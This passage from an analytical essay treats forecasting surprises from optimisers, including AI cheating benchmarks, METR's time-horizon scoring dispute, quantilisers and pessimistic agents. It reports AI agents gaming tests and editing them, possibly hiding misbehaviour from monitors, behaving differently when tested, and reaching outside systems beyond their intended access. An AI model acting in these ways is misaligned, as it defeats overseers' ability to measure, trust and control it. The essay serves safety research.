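The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, but the newer and more capable Claude models in their test cheated less than an older one. AISI found no clear link, and thought that the details of training mattered a great deal. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for reward, cheated in 13.9 per cent of runs, and the other in 0.6 per cent.

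The newest models from some companies cheat much less. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives later CheatBench results of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78 per cent for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from the security company Gray Swan, based on 25 scenarios, that range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI says that the earlier GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks.

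A falling rate doesn't show that models are finding fewer unexpected solutions, because the rate combines three probabilities:

rate = P(a shortcut exists) × P(the model finds it) × P(the model uses it)

The second probability assumes that a shortcut exists, and the third assumes that the model has found it. Suppose every task has a shortcut. An old model that finds it in 30 per cent of runs, and uses it in half of those, cheats in 15 per cent of runs. A new model that finds it in 90 per cent of runs, but uses it in only a tenth of those, cheats in 9 per cent. The new model cheats less often even though it finds the shortcut three times as often. In the test by Prasad and colleagues, six of the seven agents showed that they had recognised the problem in at least 88 per cent of the runs in which they cheated. For those agents, the rate of cheating depended largely on whether they used what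 they had found.

Most of these tests also can't directly measure how often optimisers find solutions outside the forecaster's model, because the researchers planted the shortcuts themselves and so knew about them in advance. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges in *CheatBench* that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities the benchmark's designers had planted.

Impossible tests avoid this limitation because any pass must involve cheating. Zhong and colleagues could therefore count the cheats before finding out how the models had cheated. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79 per cent of the Claude models' cheating, so a forecaster who had listed only that method would have covered most of their cases. GPT-5 and o3 each used four methods, and each method accounted for more than 14 per cent of the model's cheating. No single method therefore accounted for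 more than 58 per cent, and a forecaster who had listed only one would have missed at least two-fifths of the cases.

### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, though it did not publish a percentage. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

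| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The estimate is so sensitive partly because METR had few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more. When METR left out attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

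None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure may understate its ability. Counting cheats as successes measures how well the model gets high scores by any means, which is different from how well it does the work. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

This is a serious problem for a forecaster who relies on trends. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule alone moves the model about a year and a half along the trend. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the measurement could not serve as an independent test of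 that trend.

METR also took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. It warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. The low rates for the newest models could therefore mean either that they misbehave less or that they are better at avoiding detection.

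A case from digital evolution shows that this can happen without any intent to deceive. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a time and then rose, because the organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test environment's inputs. Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, but organisms then evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He succeeded only when he tracked copying speeds in the normal environment instead.

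The same approach could help with language models. A monitor that checks for known kinds of cheating can miss them if the model hides them. Hidden data and impossible tests are harder to get around, because they check the result without relying on what the model appears to be doing.

### How many surprises someone could have foreseen

In 2026, AI agents under test also acted on real outside systems that their testers had thought were out of reach (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). A forecaster who listed only the outcomes possible inside the test would have given these events zero probability. But striking events attract attention, so a collection of them is a poor guide to how often they occur.

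Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments that went as expected. If the people on those lists had run a million experiments between them, 90 surprises would be a rate of about one in 11,000. The true rate could also be much higher than the collection suggests, because researchers usually fix a bug without telling anyone. The stories are good evidence that surprises occur in many systems, including robots, circuits and software, but they can't show how often.

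The measured rates are biased in both directions. People who build tests of cheating tend to choose tasks that make it tempting, which raises the rate. Monitoring misses some cases, which lowers it, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, searched its records of past evaluations and found several examples of successful cheating, which people then checked.

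It is also hard to judge afterwards what a forecaster could have foreseen. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was predictable once one knows it happened. For example, returning an empty list seems an obvious way to pass a sorting test to anyone who has just read about it. A fairer way to judge is to see which loopholes people find when they look for them deliberately.

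According to a summary on daily.dev, researchers at Berkeley wrote a program that looked for weaknesses in eight major tests of AI agents. The program got nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. The weaknesses fell into seven recurring patterns, such as supplying the answers along with the test. When Thaman closed simple loopholes in his own tasks, the share of runs with cheating fell by 87.7 per cent, from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. Most of the cheating in that test therefore depended on weaknesses that a careful reviewer could have found beforehand. The models did not switch to other shortcuts that Thaman's monitoring could detect.

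Someone who knows how earlier scores were exploited could predict that the next score will have a loophole, but probably not what it will be. Krcah was building on the work of Karl Sims, whose simulated creatures had evolved to be tall and fall over when he wanted them to walk. Krcah still got towers, and when he changed the score to exclude them, he got creatures that toppled. In another project, physicists used an algorithm to search for very low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. They corrected their model, but the next solution broke a different physical law, and they gave up.

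At least one solution would have been hard to foresee even for someone who had looked carefully. Adrian Thompson used evolution to configure a computer chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. Thompson then switched off the parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit. He expected no effect, but the chip performed worse. The design relied on subtle electromagnetic effects between parts that were not wired together, and on quirks of that chip at the temperature of his laboratory. This case comes closer than any of the others to strong uncontainability, because an engineer who had seen the circuit diagram beforehand would have judged some of the parts that made it work to be useless.

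## Planning when surprise is expected

The courier firm's manager has to decide how much control to give a new route planner, even if she expects it to do something nobody has listed. Under plan X, the software would run all the deliveries by itself. Under plan Y, it would only suggest routes, and her dispatchers would check them. The table gives the value of each plan to the firm in thousands of pounds.

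| | Forecast holds | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 100 | −200 |
| Plan Y | 70 | 20 |

If the chance of a surprise is s, plan X is worth 100 − 300s on average and plan Y is worth 70 − 50s. The two are equal when s is 0.12, so X is better only if the chance of a surprise is below 12 per cent.

As in her earlier choice between two planners, the manager doesn't need to know the exact chance, only whether it is above or below the dividing line, here 12 per cent. She can choose X if the surprises from earlier planners suggest a chance between 2 and 6 per cent, and Y if they suggest one between 15 and 40 per cent, even though the second range is much wider. She has to settle on a single probability or suspend judgement only when the range includes 12 per cent.

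The same calculation works for any two plans of this kind. If X is better than Y by an amount a when the forecast holds, and worse by an amount b when it doesn't, the threshold is

a / (a + b)

Here a is 30 and b is 220. The loss of 200 is a guess about an outcome the manager can't describe, and the threshold depends heavily on it. If the loss from a surprise under plan X were only 50, the threshold would be 30 per cent, and if it were 1,000, the threshold would be about 3 per cent. She may therefore gain more from limiting the possible loss than from refining her estimate of the chance of a surprise.

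### Testing a plan against many futures

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes robust decision making, a method for planning when people don't know the probabilities of possible futures or can't agree on them. The planner starts with a plan, whereas planners usually predict the future first and then look for the best plan. A computer generates anything from hundreds to millions of futures, and the planner looks for the conditions in which the plan fails, revises it and tests it again. The aim is a plan that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

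The method measures failure by regret, which is how much better the best available alternative would have done in the same future. A plan that does badly in a future where every plan does badly has little regret.

Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tried the method on a century of economic growth and pollution. Their model divided the world into a rich North and a poor South. One plan, "No Increase", required pollution per unit of output to fall as fast as output grew in both regions. The plan looked robust at first. The researchers then ran computer searches from 500 random starting points to find the futures in which its regret was greatest. In the worst future, cleaner growth cost the South about ten times as much as it had in the past, and trying to meet the target ruined the South's economy. On a measure of human welfare that includes the environment, No Increase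 scored −7 per cent. The best alternative, which set no target for the South, scored 6 per cent, so the regret was 13 points.

The researchers revised the plan, calling the new version "Safety Valve", so that each region could relax its target if the cost exceeded 1 per cent of its national income. Its worst future was one in which pollution kept rising and caused devastating epidemics. It scored −10 per cent there, compared with −2 for the best alternative, so its regret was 8 points. That was less than the greatest regret they had found before the revision, even though −10 was a worse score than No Increase's −7. All the plans did badly in that future, so the researchers concluded that they needed more options. They suggested public health and education policies, which could make people less vulnerable to pollution.

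A computer search can find futures that people would be unlikely to write down. In the worst case for No Increase, the wealth gap between North and South at the end of the century was as large as when the book came out, but in the South's favour. Lempert and colleagues doubted that any group of experts at the time would have included this in a scenario.

But the futures still came from a model, which could vary growth rates and costs but couldn't include a cause of failure that nobody had programmed. Lempert and colleagues hoped that a sufficiently varied set of futures would contain one close enough to whatever happened, including surprises. This is reasonable when an unforeseen event has familiar effects. A delivery plan that can cope with a closed bridge may also cope with a software fault that strands the same vans. It is less reasonable when the effect is also new, as when a planner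 meets its deadlines by deceiving customers about when their parcels arrived.

A planner can also discard scenarios she needs. The searches for No Increase's worst case produced 1,502 scenarios, and the researchers discarded 837 because the populations in 2050 were outside the range they considered plausible. They also expected that users of the method might reject Safety Valve's worst case, because it assumed that future leaders in the South would care nothing about human health. Such filters are useful for excluding nonsense, but an optimiser that searches for high scores may seek out strange conditions that would seldom arise by chance. A planner who expects to face such an optimiser should therefore be slower to discard scenarios that seem strange.

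Probabilities can still be useful late in the process, when only a few conditions for failure remain. Lempert and colleagues recommended asking how different the assumed probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion, which is the same threshold calculation as before. They distrusted probabilities as a starting point for long-term policy, partly because people tend to choose probabilities that favour the policy they already support.

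### Signposts and triggers

Safety Valve is an adaptive plan because it includes a rule for changing course. Such a plan needs signposts, which are observations that prompt the planner to reconsider, and triggers, which are the levels at which she has agreed to act. Lempert and colleagues also described hedging actions, which reduce the damage if things go badly, and shaping actions, which make a good future more likely. The manager might keep her dispatchers in practice as a hedge and use complaints from drivers as a signpost.

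When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could substantially help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 met this trigger condition, but it could no longer rule it out as clearly as it had for earlier models, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They were meant to make the model harder to steal and to misuse for such weapons.

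Anthropic didn't need a precise probability because it acted when it couldn't rule out the danger. The trigger also gave it a reason to prepare the safeguards in advance. But the company wrote the rule, judged the evidence itself, and could change the rule later. A trigger restrains a planner much more if someone else can check the evidence and enforce the response.

A trigger also has to allow for delay. Suppose a developer expects danger once a model can complete tasks that take a person 32 hours. It tests its models every two months and needs six months to build safeguards, so it may need eight months' warning. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it will double twice in that time, and the developer should set the trigger at 8 hours. If the doubling time falls to two months, the length will double four times, and the trigger should be 2 hours. The 8-hour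 trigger would then be too late, even if every test were accurate.

Signposts cover only what the planner has chosen to watch. The manager may track late deliveries and fuel costs while the new software does harm that affects neither. Some optimisers also behave differently when they are being tested, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

### Choosing at random from the better options

Another approach is to limit how hard the optimiser searches. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take, weighted by how often they take them. It ranks these actions by the optimiser's score, then chooses at random from the top fraction q, keeping the same relative weights.

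Suppose the courier firm trusts its dispatchers' choices of route. If q is 1 per cent, the quantiliser discards the worst-scoring 99 per cent of their choices and draws from the rest. No route can become more than 100 times as likely as it was when the dispatchers chose. Any cost that the score ignores can therefore be at most 100 times as high on average. In general,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

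provided that the cost is never negative. If the dispatchers' routes cause £2 of unmeasured damage on average, the quantiliser's routes will cause at most £200. They will cause exactly £200 if all the damage comes from the highest-scoring 1 per cent, and about £2 if damage has nothing to do with the score. The manager doesn't need to know what the damage is or which routes cause it.

The guarantee is only useful if the trusted distribution is very safe. If the dispatchers would choose a disastrous route once in a million deliveries, a firm with 100 deliveries a day would expect one disaster in about 27 years. With a 1 per cent quantiliser, the chance could be as high as one in 10,000 deliveries, or one disaster every 100 days on average. An ordinary optimiser would choose the disastrous route every time if that route scored best.

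The quantiliser avoids the worst solutions but usually misses the best ones too. If the quality of options follows a normal curve, the best 1 per cent average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million averages 4.9. AlphaGo estimated that a human had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing move 37. A 1 per cent quantiliser that drew its options from human play would therefore choose the move at most one time in 100, however highly it rated it.

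### When the quantiliser's guarantee fails

A quantiliser is less safe when it makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps, each of which a trusted person would take one time in 100. If the person makes each choice independently, the chance of taking all ten is one in a hundred billion billion. But if each step is in the best-scoring 1 per cent when it comes up, a 1 per cent quantiliser will take all ten every time. Applying the method once to the whole sequence avoids this, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over complete plans, which is much harder to obtain. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

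*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two further difficulties. Nobody has a general way to find a trusted distribution or choose an acceptable level of risk, so a developer might keep lowering q because performance improves, until the system suddenly fails. A quantiliser also has no special reason to use the same method in a successor. MIRI replied to a similar worry by arguing that a quantiliser will probably avoid handing over to an ordinary optimiser if this is very unlikely under its trusted distribution. That is less reassuring if the people whose behaviour the distribution describes often install more powerful software themselves.

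The choice of distribution also matters more than searching less hard. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends Turner's argument about reshuffled rewards to quantilisers that start by treating all outcomes as equally likely. In the earlier example with two doors, three of the four rooms are on the right. A quantiliser that starts with equal weights on all four rooms will go right three times in four on average, whatever the value of q. It will go right less often only if the trusted distribution favours the room on the left.

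*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers scores that omit benefits as well as costs. Some of the trusted actions might have large hidden harms and others large hidden benefits, which cancel on average. A quantiliser could then select the harmful actions and leave out the beneficial ones, so if the hidden benefits have no upper limit, it has no guaranteed minimum performance. Imitating people without selecting among their actions is safer in that case, because it keeps the harms and benefits in balance.

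Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks where a high score could conflict with the intended result. A car had to get out of a valley but scored points for being far to the right. A hopping robot scored points for leaning forward. In a pinball game, a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. In all three, quantilisers trained on human demonstrations did better at the intended task than systems that fully optimised the score. But only one, a 1 per cent quantiliser controlling the robot, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied, so the tests are modest evidence for the method and don't show that its success came from the guarantee.

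The penalty that discourages a language model from departing from its original behaviour limits only the average departure, so it is a looser restraint than a quantiliser's limit on how much more likely any single action can become. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller penalties to more reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its makers wanted. Some developers nevertheless leave the penalty out, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

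They can also make the score more cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting points from answers that are unlike the model's typical ones, because the score is least reliable for those answers. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), models trained on an ordinary score did much better with a penalty for departing from their original behaviour, while models trained on a deliberately pessimistic score did better without one. In these experiments, a cautious score could therefore replace some of the restraint on the model's behaviour.

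### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that is pessimistic about the world as a whole. It gives each of its many world models a probability based on what it has observed, then selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, β. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

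Suppose a route planner has four world models and is choosing between a new route and the usual one. The table gives the expected reward for each, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| World model | Probability | New route | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 30% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 8% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 0.5 |

An ordinary optimiser would choose the new route, which averages 0.79, compared with 0.59 for the usual route. A pessimistic agent with β at 85 per cent would also choose the new route, because it would consider only models A and B. With β at 95 per cent, it would also consider model C, in which the new route is worth only 0.1, and would choose the usual route.

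An agent like this tends to avoid anything it hasn't tried, so it needs another way to learn. Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a person or a system known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor choose the next action when it estimates that the mentor could do sufficiently better than its own plan would in the worst case, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. They proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

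Their main safety result covers events that have never happened before. For any such event within a broad class, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will probably never be the first to cause the event. If the event does happen, it will probably be through an action the mentor chose. The designers don't have to describe the event or even be able to recognise it.

The proof works as follows:

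1. Take the true model of the world and make a copy that is identical until the event happens, after which every reward is zero.
2. Until the event happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can make the copy less probable relative to the original.
3. If β is high enough, the copy will probably always be among the models the agent considers.
4. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks its mentor.

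This is a remarkable answer to the problem of incomplete lists, since the guarantee applies to dangers that nobody has listed. It also needs an extreme degree of pessimism. Cohen and Hutter's upper limit on the chance of failure is

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability the agent first gives to the true model, and c is how probable the copy is relative to it. If w is 1 per cent and c is one in 1,000, then β has to be at least 99.99999 per cent to keep the chance of failure within 1 per cent. Letting the mentor make the early decisions can help, because the agent can then start its own work with more confidence in the true model.

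The true model must also be among those the agent considers, which is the grain of truth problem again. Cohen and Hutter address this by including an enormous range of models, but this makes the agent impossible to run in practice except in very simple cases. They hope approximations will keep some of the agent's safety. Their performance result holds only in the long run, with no limit on how long that may take.

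The guarantee is also no better than the mentor, and a human mentor might cause an unprecedented disaster by choosing an action whose effects they don't understand. If a harmful event has already happened once, the theorem doesn't stop the agent from causing it again.

The agent's caution applies to good events as well as bad ones. A cure for a disease would be unprecedented, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new disaster of similar complexity would probably not produce the cure unless its mentor took the decisive step. The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns a reward of 1, and "tails", which earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

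### Reversible steps, reserves and limits on access

A planner who can't redesign the optimiser can still reduce her losses from a surprise. Suppose the manager pays £10,000 for a contract that lets her cancel plan X quickly, which reduces the loss from a surprise by £150,000. Plan X with the contract is then worth £90,000 if the forecast holds and −£60,000 if it doesn't. The table compares its average value with those of the original plans.

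| Chance of a surprise | Plan X | X with the contract | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85 | 82.5 | 67.5 |
| 12% | 64 | 72 | 64 |
| 20% | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The contract is worth buying if the chance of a surprise is between about 7 and 20 per cent. If the manager knows only that the chance is between 5 and 20 per cent, the contract is still a good choice, because on average it is never more than £2,500 worse than the best plan, whereas plan X could be £20,000 worse and plan Y £17,500 worse.

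Being able to cancel helps only if she notices the problem while she can still undo it. She can switch the software off, but she can't take back customers' addresses once it has published them, or bring back a pedestrian killed by a van. She may also not notice a slow harm until the firm has dismissed the dispatchers it would need to return to the old system.

Spare capacity helps when a surprise interrupts something the firm needs, even if nobody understands the cause. The manager could keep enough dispatchers to plan urgent deliveries by hand. A second computer running the same software would be a worse reserve, because the same fault could stop both. Suppose the main system and the reserve each fail on 2 per cent of days. If the failures are independent, both will fail on 0.04 per cent of days. But if one in ten of the main system's failures also disables the reserve, both will fail on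 about 0.24 per cent of days, six times as often. Reserves don't prevent harm to other people, since the vans may keep running while they endanger children outside a school.

The limits on access that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reduce the range of possible surprises, including ones nobody has listed. For example, a planner that controls five vans can't block every road in a city. But the manager may be wrong about where the limits are, as some people testing AI agents were in 2026. A system can also do harm through actions it is allowed to take, or through people who act on its advice.

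These measures work best together if they don't depend on the same assumption. If the software can alter the records that the manager uses to detect problems, she may not know when to cancel the contract or call on her dispatchers. Keeping those records outside the software's control makes the other two protections more reliable.

### The cost of being prepared

Nobody can afford to prepare for everything. If the real chance of a surprise is 2 per cent, plan X is worth 94 on average and plan Y only 69. A manager who chose Y every time would give up more than a quarter of her profit, and a bolder competitor might put her out of business. When a decision is small and she can recover from the losses, she should often accept the surprises and learn from them.

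But she doesn't need a separate preparation for every possible surprise. The cancellation contract covers many different faults, and its price doesn't rise with the number of ways the software could go wrong. She can also cap her spending. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) makes this point about climate policy, where a safety valve would keep emissions falling without letting the cost grow too high.

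Planning for surprise can still favour acting, because doing nothing has its own results and the planner has to test it like any other plan. Popper and colleagues warned that uncertainty often leads people to do nothing, or to take steps that make the long term worse. If keeping the old software is worth zero, plan X is better than doing nothing when the chance of a surprise is below 33 per cent, or below 60 per cent with the cancellation contract. Plan Y is better however likely a surprise is, because it makes a profit even when there is one.

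Comparing plans by regret also counts the benefits that caution gives up. The No Increase plan failed its test in a future where strict environmental targets kept the South from becoming rich. A planner who looked only for environmental disasters would have missed that failure. The objection is stronger against methods that consider only the worst case. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, and their own agent relies on its mentor to keep it from avoiding everything new.

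Planning is hardest when a surprise could destroy nearly everything the planner values. If a surprise under plan X would mean a loss of 30,000 instead of 200, X is better than plan Y only if the chance of a surprise is below 0.1 per cent, and few forecasters could justify an estimate that low for a new kind of system. However, plan Y may also carry a small chance of the same disaster. For example, if a developer holds back a powerful AI system, a less careful rival might release one first. The choice then depends on whether X adds more than about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster. To decide, the planner must compare two small probabilities and may have no record from which to estimate either.
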